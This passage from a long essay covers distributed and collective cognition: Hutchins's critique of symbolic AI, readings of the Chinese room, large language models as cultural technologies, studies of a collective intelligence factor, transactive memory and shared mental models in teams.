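Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts studied another kind of naval crew in *Collective Mind in Organizations* (1993). On the flight deck of an aircraft carrier, large numbers of people launch and land aircraft in a small and dangerous space. Weick and Roberts argued that they avoid disaster through "heedful interrelating", in which each person keeps in mind how their work fits with everyone else's and puts the needs of the joint operation first. For example, a heedful sailor who is ordered to chain down an aircraft would also check that the next one has room to pass, because following the order exactly may not ensure that.

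Weick and Roberts used "collective mind" to mean this pattern of action. They expected accidents to become more likely as heed declined, even if everyone kept doing their assigned job. They also thought newcomers learned heed from veterans who talked candidly about past mistakes. The study develops a theory from field observation and does not measure how much heed reduces accidents. Heed is also hard to judge fairly after an accident, because any crew can look careless then.

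*On Your Watch: Automation on the Bridge* analyses the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket, Massachusetts, in June 1995, and warns against judging the crew with hindsight. Outsiders, who know how the voyage ended, wonder how the officers could have failed to cross-check their position. The paper instead starts from how things looked to the crew.

The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the accident to the cable of the ship's satellite-navigation antenna, which had come loose soon after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, with only a small change on its display, and went on producing positions that ignored wind and current. For more than 30 hours the officers plotted those positions, which looked fine, and by then the ship was about 17 miles off course. When a buoy appeared on the radar about where the chief officer expected one,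 the officer mistook it for the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes. Later the captain asked the second officer whether the next buoy had come into view. The second officer had not seen it, but trusted the satellite position and said yes.

The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had procedures, an experienced captain and several people looking at the same chart. Two checks that each catch nine errors in ten will together miss only one in a hundred, provided they fail independently. But the plotted positions, the expected time of the first buoy and the second officer's answer all depended on the same receiver. The ship also carried a receiver for Loran, a separate radio-navigation system, which would have shown the discrepancy, but the officers on watch did not compare the two receivers' positions.

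## Did classical AI mistake organised groups for individual minds?

Charts, instruments and several people share the work of fixing a ship's position, so a good fix reveals little about what any one sailor has in mind. In the last chapter of *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins used this point to criticise cognitive science and the artificial intelligence research that developed alongside it. He argued that researchers had looked at what people can do with other people and things, and had then placed all the machinery for it inside one person. He later called this a "fundamental category error". His target was symbolic AI, which dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s and used symbols and rules that programmers wrote by hand.

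### From the desk to the inside of the head

The argument starts with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1936 described an abstract machine that could do any calculation a person can do by following rules. He modelled it on a human "computer", which then meant someone who calculated for a living. This person writes symbols in squares on paper, looks at only a few squares at a time, and chooses each step according to the symbols in view and a "state of mind". The machine replaces the paper with a tape and the states of mind with a short list of internal conditions.

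Suppose the squares contain 1011 and a clerk starts at the right-hand end with two rules. If the square contains a 1, the clerk changes it to 0 and moves one square left. If it contains a 0 or is empty, the clerk writes 1 and stops. The clerk therefore changes two 1s to 0s and the next 0 to 1, leaving 1100. In binary, 1011 is eleven and 1100 is twelve, so the clerk has added one. To do this, the clerk only had to tell two marks apart and move a pencil, and did not need to know that the marks were numbers.

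Hutchins credited the adding to the clerk, the paper and the rules together. The clerk's own part is to see, write and follow the rules, which are different abilities from adding. Turing's machine reproduces the adding, so Hutchins concluded that Turing had modelled "the computational properties of a sociocultural system". Electronic computers could later follow the rules without a clerk, and so without the clerk's eyes, hands or reasons for wanting the sum. When the founders of cognitive science then took the computer as their model of the mind, according to Hutchins, they moved the paper and the rules from the desk into the clerk's head. On this view, a symbolic AI program models a sociocultural system with the human being removed.

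In *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, a UC San Diego guide for students, Hutchins describes the mistake as assuming that an organised group has the same cognitive properties as its members. He thought it also did harm outside AI. In a passage that Latour quotes in Keller and Bazerman's symposium, he warned that anyone who looks for the source of technology only inside individual minds will take simple technology as evidence of "primitive" minds. Latour recalled a similar case from Hutchins's first book. Outsiders had thought that Trobriand Islanders reasoned badly, but the supposed mistakes disappeared when Hutchins studied the complicated system of land ownership they were reasoning about.

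The early history supports much of the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Turing wrote English instructions during the Second World War for human computers working on German codes, who did not need to know what the instructions achieved. He later wrote a chess program for a person to carry out on paper. But Turing does not seem to have made the mistake himself. Brooks (2011) points out that Turing's 1948 paper *Intelligent Machinery* called building an embodied intelligence a "sure" route to a thinking machine, and rejected it only because it was impractical at the time. Turing's paper also discusses "cultural search", the human community's collective search for new methods.

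### Symbols as a hypothesis about people

Newell and Simon deliberately extended their ideas about computers to the mind. In a 1975 lecture, published in 1976, they proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This means that anything generally intelligent will turn out to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough one could be organised to be intelligent. *Situated Action*, by Vera and Simon, describes such a system as having symbols, relations that join them into larger structures, a memory that stores them, and processes that work on them. These processes build symbol structures from sensory input, produce structures that cause movement, and change what is in memory.

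The Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, proved theorems in symbolic logic, which people do with pencil and paper. Herbert Simon, one of its creators, recalled in his autobiography that in January 1956, before the program ran on a computer, he tried it out by giving cards to his family and some students, each of whom acted as one part of it. An organised group of people therefore carried out the program, which fits Hutchins's account of what such programs resemble.

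Newell and Simon's hypothesis can still be true even if they reached it by poor reasoning. They expected researchers to test it by building programs and comparing the programs' steps with those of people thinking aloud. Hutchins's argument shows that success at symbolic tasks is weak evidence for symbols in the head, since a person with paper and rules would succeed too. It does not show that the head contains no symbols, and Hutchins accepted that it contains some. In another sentence that Latour quotes, he wrote that symbols seem to be "in the world first and only later in the head" as a person develops. For example, someone who adds 27 and 45 without paper has learned to do mentally what people first learn to do on a page. The disagreement is about whether such routines reveal the mind's basic design or a skill it has learned.

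Hutchins (2008) suggested that, in human evolution, new cultural practices may have made modern thought possible, with brains adapting afterwards. He thought this as likely as the brain having to change first.

Vera and Simon could answer that they had not removed the human, because their definition includes perception and movement. In his reply to them, Clancey objected to their remark that nobody knows how the brain represents symbols, and asked whose symbols they meant. A scientist may describe someone's behaviour very well in symbols even if the brain doesn't use those symbols. Like Hutchins, Clancey was warning against mistaking an observer's description for a mechanism inside the person, though he still thought symbolic models were useful for understanding behaviour.

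### Two readings of the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment in 1980 that Hutchins later put to a different use. Searle imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. He matches shapes according to the rules and passes out characters that make good answers, so the people outside suppose that the room contains a Chinese speaker. Following the rules amounts to running a computer program, and Searle argued that this would not make him understand Chinese. He concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding, so a computer would not understand Chinese just by running the same program.

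According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle called the systems reply perhaps the most common objection. On this view, the person in the room does not understand Chinese, but the whole system, which includes the rule book and the notes, does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and characters and do all the work in his head while walking about outdoors. He would then be the entire system, and would still not know what the Chinese word for hamburger meant.

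Hutchins called Searle's Chinese room a sociocultural cognitive system, and liked it because it shows so clearly that the room and its occupant have different abilities. Searle, the characters and the rule book together seem to speak Chinese, though Searle himself speaks none. Searle used the case to argue that a computer does not understand, whereas Hutchins used it to argue that a computer is a poor model of a person. A program that produces the same answers as the room is a model of the room, and we can learn hardly anything about the occupant from it. This argument works whether or not the room understands anything, because it requires only that the room seem to speak Chinese.

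Searle and Hutchins also disagree about what memorising the rules would change. For Searle it would change nothing important, because there would still be no understanding. For Hutchins it would change a good deal, because the person would remember the rules instead of looking them up, and would have made an artifact part of their own skill.

An earlier story describes a group more like a ship's crew. In Anatoly Mickevich's "The Game" (1961), 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, each doing small calculations on numbers from a neighbour and passing on the results. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Somebody who studied one student would find a person doing binary arithmetic, with no sign that it was part of a translation.

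The literary scholar Katherine Hayles went further in the National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room*. She held that the room can "know" Chinese, at least in a behavioural sense, and counted the basket, the rule book and even the slot in the door as cognizers. But if the slot is a cognizer, the word does little to distinguish a person who translates a message from an opening the message passes through.

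### What one can accept without group minds

Blomberg separated four claims in Hutchins's work, which readers often accept or reject as a package.

| Claim | What it says | Who might accept it without the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnography | Cognitive science has a poor idea of what minds are for, and watching people at work would improve it | Anybody, including someone who believes in symbols in the head |
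| Computation | A team with its tools computes, and cognitive science should study it as a unit | Adams, Aizawa and Rupert accept that it computes, but not that it is cognitive |
| Extension | A person's thinking sometimes includes things outside the body | Clark, who keeps the individual at the centre |
| Agency | A team with its tools can itself remember, perceive or reason | Somebody who believes in group minds but thinks each member's thinking stays in the head |

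Blomberg discusses the category error under ethnography, as a claim that takes no position on where thinking happens. The error requires only that an arrangement of people and paper can do things its members cannot do alone, and that researchers credited those things to the members. One can therefore agree that symbolic AI modelled such an arrangement and still deny that a navigation team has a mind.

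Getting from there to group minds is harder. Hutchins drew a system's boundary where little information crosses it. Blomberg pointed out that this rule would divide the ship's team, because the telephone between the bearing takers and the bridge carries only landmark names and a few digits. Blomberg concluded that treating the whole team as a subject for cognitive science, and not just for social science, depends on the agency claim. Blomberg suggested that this claim would make sense if the system computed with representations that were not representations for any of its members.

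Shalizi looked for such representations on the ship and found none, not even the chart. He thought a brain does have them, because our ideas are not located in particular neurons and can only be explained by representations that belong to many neurons together. The closest thing in Hutchins's material may be the division of labour that formed after the gyrocompass failed, before anybody understood it, but this was a way of sharing out a calculation and did not represent anything.

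Rupert set a stricter condition, that a group's representations must be mental ones. Charts and logs have meaning by convention, for people who can read them, and he argued that they don't count as mental representations under several well-known theories. He preferred to say that thinking depends very heavily on tools and surroundings but takes place in the head. Adams and Aizawa hold a similar view, based on a "mark of the cognitive" that they find only in brains.

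Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "cognition". The philosopher Ronald Giere proposed treating it as a technical term, so that a system counts as cognitive if it produces knowledge. By this definition, a system that works out a ship's position is cognitive, even though it is the plotter who knows the position. Hutchins can therefore keep using the term without claiming that the ship has beliefs.

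### Too far from orthodoxy, or too close

Shalizi also objected that nothing Hutchins observed conflicts with the orthodox picture, in which a team is one more environment for individual problem-solvers. People divide a task so that each step is easy, but which steps are easy depends on how individuals process information, which was Simon's subject. A slide rule helps because reading a scale is easier than working out a logarithm in one's head. Shalizi could imagine Simon using Hutchins's facts to illustrate Simon's own theory. Shalizi added that the findings were close to common sense, and that people with much the same common sense had been redesigning the navy Hutchins studied for centuries.

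This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the fieldwork refuted orthodox cognitive science. It is a weaker answer to the charge of a category error, because that error is to infer from a team's correct logarithms that someone on the team has a mental procedure for computing them. A theorist who says that a slide rule spares its user from computing logarithms has already given up that inference.

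Graham Button, of the Xerox research centre in Cambridge, criticised Hutchins from the other side in a *Book Review* (1997). He admired the account of navigation but thought that Hutchins should have questioned the computational model instead of extending it to social life, since a model that is wrong about minds will be just as wrong about culture. Button held that the description would be no weaker without its cognitive vocabulary, and that sociologists already had accounts of how people coordinate their work. This seems too severe for a bearing or a landing speed. People pass on and transform these numbers, and following them shows where a wrong one could get through. Button's point is stronger for parts of the work that don't involve such numbers, like sailors taking orders or covering for one another.

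In the symposium, Latour praised the same boldness that worried Shalizi. He observed that many social scientists grant that computers have captured abstract reasoning and ask only for the body, the emotions and society to be put back. Hutchins disputed that computers had captured it, because he saw formal reasoning as what people do with symbols, tools and one another. But Latour also thought a traditional psychologist could object that quartermasters apply routine knowledge, whereas a Galileo produces new knowledge, perhaps alone. Latour thought that historians of science had shown discoveries to be collective too, and complained that Hutchins had made almost no use of their work. For claims about AI that does research, the argument that discovery is collective matters more than Hutchins's example of the ship.

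If researchers had wrongly attributed the abilities of a person working with tools and colleagues to something inside the person, Hutchins had to explain how those abilities do arise. He later called his book's explanation "profoundly incomplete" because it said almost nothing about the body, even though he had criticised symbolic AI for leaving out the human.

His later examples show what was missing. In one, from his student Amaya Becvar, the head of a molecular biology laboratory is explaining how a protein called thrombin might change shape. She aligns her hand with a diagram of the molecule, lifts it, and says that the molecule moves "either like this or like this". At the first "like this", her fingertips come together like the mouth of a purse, and at the second, her fingers rotate. Someone reading a transcript would know that there were two hypotheses but not what they were.

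### Models that learn from the human record

Large language models fit Hutchins's argument less neatly than symbolic programs did. Developers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, rather than writing the model's rules themselves. The training text is an enormous collection of human writing, including the work of hospitals, courts, laboratories and newspapers. People could therefore make a newer version of the same mistake by crediting a single machine with what many organised groups worked out.

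The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans made a similar case in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025. They argued that large models are a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies before them, and that it is a misconception to treat the models primarily as intelligent agents. A market price, for example, sums up what many buyers and sellers know, and nobody supposes that the price wants anything. The argument fits Shalizi's 1998 position that thinking can be collective without a collective thinker.

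The article is convincing about where the abilities come from. If someone asks a model how to treat a burn, the answer draws on generations of doctors, nurses and textbook writers. But where an ability came from doesn't settle what it depends on now. A clerk who relies on paper cannot do the sum without it, whereas a model copied to a laptop with no network connection will still answer the question about the burn. On Hutchins's own account, people also acquire many symbolic skills from the world around them before they can use them alone, and those skills are still their own.

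Some philosophers think that the model, or something it produces, is an agent in its own right. The virtual mind reply to Searle holds that a running program can create an agent distinct from both the machine and its operator, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now gives ChatGPT as an example. David Cole, who developed this reply, imagined asking the Chinese room how tall it was and what it had eaten for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's, so any understanding behind them would belong to another agent, whose beliefs and desires came from the program and its database. Searle's ignorance of Chinese therefore does not rule out understanding in the room, but the argument does not show that such an agent exists. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued more directly that some systems built on language models have beliefs and desires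 according to several leading theories, because these systems store observations and plans in words and act on them.

Farrell and co-authors wrote "primarily", which allows for both descriptions. A model can be a summary of what people have written and also a system that acts when somebody connects it to tools and gives it a goal. Saha, Brooker and colleagues make a stronger claim. From a rereading of Turing's 1936 paper, they argue that the achievements people attribute to AI come from their own hands-on work with computers, not from the machines in isolation. That describes the clerk well, and also someone who works with a chatbot to get a usable paragraph. It is less convincing for an AI agent that works for hours between human instructions, although people still chose the task and built the tools.

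Such an agent may rely on notes, a search engine, programs that test its work, and other agents. Crediting everything it does to the model alone repeats the category error Hutchins described. But it would also be a mistake to assume, without checking, that the agent needs these aids, or that its dependence on human culture limits how far AI can improve itself. Hutchins could not ask an airline to land a plane without its speed markers, but a developer can test how much a model depends on its notes by running it on the same task with and without them.

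## Whether groups have a general intelligence of their own

Hutchins watched each crew do one job, and did not ask whether a crew that was good at fixing its position would also be good at planning a voyage or settling an argument. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked this about small groups. They found that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and attributed this to a general ability of the group, which they called the collective intelligence factor, or *c*. The members' own intelligence barely predicted *c*. Together these findings would be good evidence that a group's ability is separate from that of its members, but other researchers have disputed both.

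Woolley and colleagues took their method from research on individuals. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman documented that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. This was not inevitable, since practising one skill might mean neglecting another. Psychologists call the factor common to the tests general intelligence, or *g*, and it is the main thing IQ tests measure.

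### What a factor explains

Suppose four groups each do three tasks, marked out of ten.

| Group | Puzzles | Typing | Brainstorming | Group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Groups that score well on one of these tasks tend to score well on the others, mainly because group A is best at all of them. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that scores on one task don't tend to rise or fall as scores on the other rise. Here, every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.4.

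Factor analysis finds a single number for each group that reproduces as much of the table as possible. In this simple case the best number is the group's average. The squared differences between the scores and 5, the average for every task, add up to 60. If every score is replaced by its group's average, they add up to 36. The factor therefore explains 36/60, or 60 per cent, of the variation. It does not explain the other 40 per cent, which includes differences such as group B being better at puzzles than at brainstorming.

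This percentage describes the differences between groups. It does not mean that 60 per cent of a group's success comes from general ability. It also depends on the number of tasks. Even if three tasks had nothing in common, a factor could explain a third of the variation by matching the scores on one task perfectly and the other two not at all. With five unrelated tasks, it could explain a fifth.

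### Forty groups and a game of checkers

In their first study, Woolley and colleagues assigned people at random to 40 groups of three, which worked together for up to five hours. The groups brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, judged a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed out a text. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.28. The first factor explained 43 per cent of the variation and the second 18 per cent. In tests of individual intelligence, the first factor usually explains 30 to 50 per cent.

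With five tasks, the starting point is 20 per cent, so 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers' benchmark for ruling out chance works out at about 28 per cent. When they counted only the variation that the tasks shared, the factor explained 31 per cent. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) lists how closely each task followed the factor. Squaring those figures shows that the factor accounted for about half of the differences in puzzle scores but only a tenth of those in brainstorming.

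Each group ended the session by playing checkers against a computer. A group's *c* score from the earlier tasks correlated at 0.52 with how well it played, accounting for about 27 per cent of the differences in play. The members' average intelligence correlated with play at only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. A second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, found a similar first factor. Its final task was to design and build a house under strict rules, and the correlation between *c* and performance fell to 0.28. Across both studies, *c* correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with that of the highest-scoring member.

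Social perceptiveness predicted *c* (a correlation of 0.26), but cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not. The researchers measured social perceptiveness with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of their eyes. Among groups whose members wore badges that recorded who was speaking, those in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (a correlation of −0.41 between *c* and the unevenness of turns). Groups with more women scored higher, largely because women did better on the Eyes test. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) found that the Eyes test predicted *c* equally well in groups that communicated only by text, so the test measures more than skill at reading faces.

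None of this shows that taking equal turns makes a group more capable. One person may take over when a group is struggling, so uneven turns could be a result of poor performance.

### Smart groups or smart members

Bates and Gupta ran three studies in Britain and India, with 26, 40 and 40 groups. They also found a large general factor but, according to Rowe and colleagues, concluded that the members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. They saw no need for a separate collective intelligence.

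Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Bates and Gupta used tests that are known to depend heavily on individual intelligence, such as filling in missing letters. Woolley and colleagues chose tasks by the kind of cooperation they require, and one would not expect an IQ test to predict how fast three people can type into a shared document. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, tested 105 pairs of students on reasoning problems with a single right answer. The members' average intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the pair's ability. Social sensitivity, measured with a test other than the Eyes test, also helped, but equal turn-taking did not.

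The choice of tasks does not fully explain why the studies' results differ. In Woolley's first study, members solved pattern puzzles alone and their group later solved similar ones together, yet the members' scores and the group's score had a correlation of only 0.19. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) found a correlation of 0.69 between members' average IQ and their group's score on such puzzles. Both studies were small. Woolley's result, from 40 groups, is compatible with a true correlation of about −0.1 to 0.5, and Rowe's, from 29 groups, with one of about 0.4 to 0.8. These ranges overlap slightly, so chance might explain the difference, but the groups may also have worked differently. In some groups, for example, a member with the right answer may have failed to persuade the others.

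The 2024 study also shows how easily a small sample can produce an apparent failure to replicate. Rowe and colleagues reported little or no relationship between social perceptiveness and group performance because their correlation of 0.27 was not statistically significant. But Woolley and colleagues had found almost exactly the same correlation. The 2024 result for turn-taking is harder to reconcile with the original study, since groups with uneven turns did slightly better.

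### One factor, two or three

Credé and Howardson reanalysed six samples in 2017 and doubted that there was a general factor, because it was too weakly related to some of the tasks and because the effort and abilities of individual members might have inflated the correlations. A group whose members are bored, for example, will do badly on every task, which makes its scores look consistent. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the first objection rested on a misinterpretation of the evidence and that the data did not support the second, but they agreed that the measures needed improving.

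The first objection has some merit, because the factor explained so little of the variation in brainstorming scores. But an ordinary IQ test can have the same weakness. When Rowe and colleagues analysed one taken by 85 students, its general factor explained 30 per cent of the variation on average, about the same as *c* in the group studies. The objection about effort is partly a dispute over definitions. Woolley, in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, counts effort among the processes that produce collective intelligence. On that view, a group that keeps its members trying has a real advantage, and there is no reason to subtract that advantage.

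*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) has the largest body of data, combining 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the general factor explained 44 per cent of the variation, very close to the figures from 2010. How the groups worked together predicted *c* better than the members' skill did, about twice as well according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). This comparison probably favours the group processes, because one of them is the amount of work that members put in, and groups that do more work on a test would be expected to score higher on it.

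Rowe and colleagues pointed out that all 22 studies came from the same research programme and used its own online tests. Riedl and colleagues had left out studies by other researchers, most of which had reached different conclusions. In their 2021 review, Rowe and colleagues found that Woolley's team had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but that every independent attempt had failed at least in part. Some found the factor but interpreted it differently, as Bates and Gupta did when they explained it by IQ. Barlow and Dennis tested 86 groups that communicated by text and found that only half of the correlations between tasks were positive.

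The same review found an average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on later tasks, across 857 groups. For members' average IQ, the correlation was 0.06, across 366 groups. But only one of the eight samples behind the first figure came from outside Woolley's team, and the second figure is suspiciously low, because three earlier meta-analyses of team performance found an average correlation with members' IQ of 0.28. Rowe and colleagues estimated that about 80 per cent of the studies had too few groups to detect effects of this size reliably, and advised organisations not to adopt *c* yet.

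Researchers who accept that groups have measurable abilities also disagree about how many. In Rowe's 2024 study, the best model had two factors, one for reasoning and one for acquired knowledge, similar to a long-standing theory of individual intelligence. It fitted the data better than a single-factor model but still poorly by the usual standards, and the study's 29 groups are too few to settle the matter. *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Graf, Gimpel and Barlow, 2019) combined 13 studies covering 745 teams and proposed three factors, for generating ideas, resolving conflict and carrying out tasks.

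Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, have since proposed a different three: collective memory (which includes knowing who knows what), attention and reasoning. Their model is hierarchical, with a general ability above the three narrower ones. It fitted best in established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together. This is more plausible than a single number, but it rests on the same 22 studies, so the objection that the evidence comes from one programme still stands.

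### Separate from IQ, or separate from the members

Members' intelligence matters a great deal on problems with right answers, so the evidence does not support the strong claim that it hardly matters. But a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation between pairs unexplained. Some of that variation is measurement error, and some reflects members' other traits, such as confidence, which Blanchard and colleagues found to be about as good a predictor as intelligence.

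Social perceptiveness is a trait of individuals too, and someone who scores well on the Eyes test takes that skill to the next group. If perceptive members make a group good at many tasks, the group's ability is separate from their IQ but still comes from its members. Turn-taking would be better evidence of an ability that belongs to the group, but independent studies have not confirmed its effect. A more direct test would put the same people into several groups in turn and measure how consistently each person raised or lowered the groups' scores. The result would also bear on whether better models are enough to make a better team of AI agents.

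Even if members' intelligence determines which group does best, a group can still outperform its members. Rowe and colleagues describe a study by Kosinski and colleagues in which people took an IQ test alone and scored 122 on average. The researchers then put them into imaginary groups of 12 and gave each group whichever answer most of its members had chosen. These groups scored the equivalent of 145, although their members had never spoken to one another. The gain came from the way the researchers combined the answers, which is a simple form of organisation. Hutchins's claim that groups have abilities their members lack therefore does not depend on whether *c* exists.

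### Strangers in a laboratory and a crew on a bridge

The tests usually take an hour or two, and the groups have two to six members, most of whom have just met. The groups have no ranks, no records from previous work and no trade to practise. Most of the later tasks on which *c* predicted performance were games, laboratory exercises or student projects, although Carnegie Mellon University reports that *c* has also predicted performance in consulting, military and software teams.

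A deeper difference from what Hutchins studied is that every group in such an experiment gets the same tasks, software and instructions, and *c* measures only how the groups differ. If every navigation team learned the three-minute rule, they might all calculate their ship's speed more quickly, yet the differences between them could stay the same. A study of *c* would not detect the improvement. Such studies can show which people work well together, but they reveal little about how much charts, logs and procedures contribute.

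A crew or a laboratory also does not need general ability of this kind. A team can bring ships safely into harbour every week even if it is poor at brainstorming.

The advice to share the talking equally may not carry over either. *Collective Attention and Collective Intelligence* describes an experiment with 584 people in 146 teams. Members of teams with a stable hierarchy spoke in a more cooperative, synchronised way, while members of teams with an unstable hierarchy or none interrupted each other more. Blanchard and colleagues found that pairs who did much better together than alone shared turns less equally than the weakest pairs, perhaps because the more capable member took the lead. On a ship's bridge, the procedure largely determines who speaks and when, and a bearing taker who tried to talk as much as everyone else would delay the fix.

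## How team members know who knows what

Most of the groups in studies of the collective intelligence factor had only just met. People who have lived or worked together for longer know whom to ask. In a power cut, someone who doesn't know where the candles are can ask a partner who does. In the mid-1980s the American psychologist Daniel Wegner called this arrangement *transactive memory*. It consists of a group's way of dividing up what it has to remember, together with its members' knowledge of who knows what.

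Wegner later compared such a group to a computer network and described three processes that both depend on. Members keep a directory of who knows what, send new information to the right person, and use the directory to find it again. Suppose one of three partners in a building firm deals with permits. Whoever opens a letter about a permit passes it to that partner. Months later, when a customer asks whether the roof can go higher, the other two only need to remember who handles permits.

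People build these directories from fairly limited evidence. According to *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991), they start with stereotypes, such as what they expect men or women to know. They then add their agreements (one of them handles the bills), what they learn about each other's interests, and who had access to the information. For example, someone who has just spoken to the host of a party probably knows when it starts.

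### Couples and strangers

Wegner and colleagues tested the idea on 59 student couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people stayed with their partner and others worked with a stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences on subjects such as food, history and television, and tried to remember an underlined word or phrase in each. They could not discuss who would learn what. The experimenters told half of the pairs which person was the "expert" on each subject, and assigned no experts in the other half. Each person then wrote down what they remembered in a separate room, and an item counted as remembered if either person in the pair wrote it down.

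| Average items recalled | No assigned subjects | Assigned subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

Couples had a small advantage when no subjects were assigned, but the researchers called it not particularly robust. The reversal is more striking, with strangers doing better than couples when subjects were assigned. The experimenters had copied the assignments from other people's answers, so history might go to the partner who didn't usually handle it. This could disrupt a couple's existing division of knowledge, which strangers didn't have.

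This experiment tested how couples divide up learning, but not how they retrieve things by asking each other. It also leaves open whether a couple has a memory of its own. *Transactive memory in small intimate groups*, a 2018 review, lists measuring "genuine emergence" among the theory's main difficulties. The couples' 31 items were what two people had written down, with duplicates removed, so a sceptic about group minds can accept the result and say that each person had learned what to leave to the other.

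### Building a radio

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) extended the question from couples to work groups. They taught people to assemble a radio, some in groups of three and others alone. A week later, those who had trained together worked in the same groups, and those who had trained alone worked in new groups of three. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

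Members of such groups might also like each other more or try harder. The researchers therefore studied videotapes for signs of transactive memory: whether members specialised in different parts of the job, worked together smoothly and trusted one another's knowledge. They concluded that these three factors explained most of the benefit. This is weaker evidence than the difference in the radios, because a group that is doing well for some other reason will also look smooth and trusting on tape. But Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later laboratory and workplace studies consistently linked transactive memory to better performance.

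### When somebody leaves

If a team's competence depends on knowing its members, replacing one of them should make it perform worse. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018) describes a 2007 experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which groups that had one member replaced did worse than both groups that stayed the same and groups whose members had all changed. The remaining members tended to ignore what the newcomer offered and expected that person to fill the departed member's place, while completely new groups had no old arrangement to fall back on.

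Argote and colleagues then asked whether the damage depends on how a group communicates. They gave 109 groups of four a programming task and taught each member about a different part of the software, without telling them that their information differed. In some groups anyone could message anyone else, while in others all messages had to go through one central member. After a 30-minute practice, the researchers replaced one person in some of the groups. The newcomer received the same training as the person who had left, so the group lost that person's practice and familiarity but none of the information.

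Among groups where everyone could talk to everyone, those that had a member replaced made about 0.7 more errors in the finished program than those that didn't. Among centralised groups, those with a replacement made about 1.6 fewer. The average for all groups was 2 errors. The increase of 0.7 could easily be chance, but the contrast between the two kinds of group is better supported, and the number of useful new ideas showed the same pattern. Without turnover, the open groups had stronger transactive memory, according to a questionnaire. But newcomers to centralised groups received a larger share of the messages and could see immediately who they had to report to.

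A ship's navigation team is closer to the centralised groups. A new bearing taker does not need to find out who wants the bearings, because the job and the telephone circuit determine who receives them. This may help explain how navies cope with constantly losing experienced sailors, although the ship's crew also relies on experienced members who have done the newcomer's job. Argote and Ren (2012) extend the idea to whole organisations, where knowing who knows what can help a firm rearrange its resources when conditions change.

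### Models that agree and models that are right

Transactive memory lets team members know different things, but other coordination depends on a *shared mental model*, an understanding of the task or the team that members hold in common. Lim and Klein (2006) explain that this is supposed to help teammates anticipate each other when there is no time to talk. For example, a pilot who knows what the other pilot will do at 500 feet can prepare for it without asking.

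In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) studied 56 pairs of students who flew missions in a flight-combat simulation. Each student separately judged how closely various aspects of the task and of teamwork were related. Pairs with more similar judgements went on to work together better and do better in the missions. The quality of their teamwork accounted for the whole link between similarity and results. But the researchers only measured similarity, so it may not have caused the better results. Pairs may have agreed, and done well, because both members understood the game.

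Researchers can measure agreement by correlating the two people's ratings, as *Evaluating shared mental model measures* describes. Suppose two players rate three connections from 1 to 7. Both give 6 to speed and turning, 2 to speed and fuel, and 1 to turning and fuel, so their ratings have a correlation of 1. An experienced instructor gives the same ratings except for speed and fuel, which gets a 6 because flying fast uses a lot of fuel. The instructor's ratings have a correlation of about 0.65 with each player's. The players will predict each other's turns very well, but neither will think to slow down before the fuel runs out.

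Team members can agree about who knows what and still be wrong, just as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* agreed on the wrong position for their ship. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* points out that how widely members share beliefs about who is the expert can vary separately from how accurate those beliefs are. If all three partners in the building firm wrongly believe that one of them understands drainage, they will send every question about drains to that person, and nobody will check the answers.

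### How strongly these things go with performance

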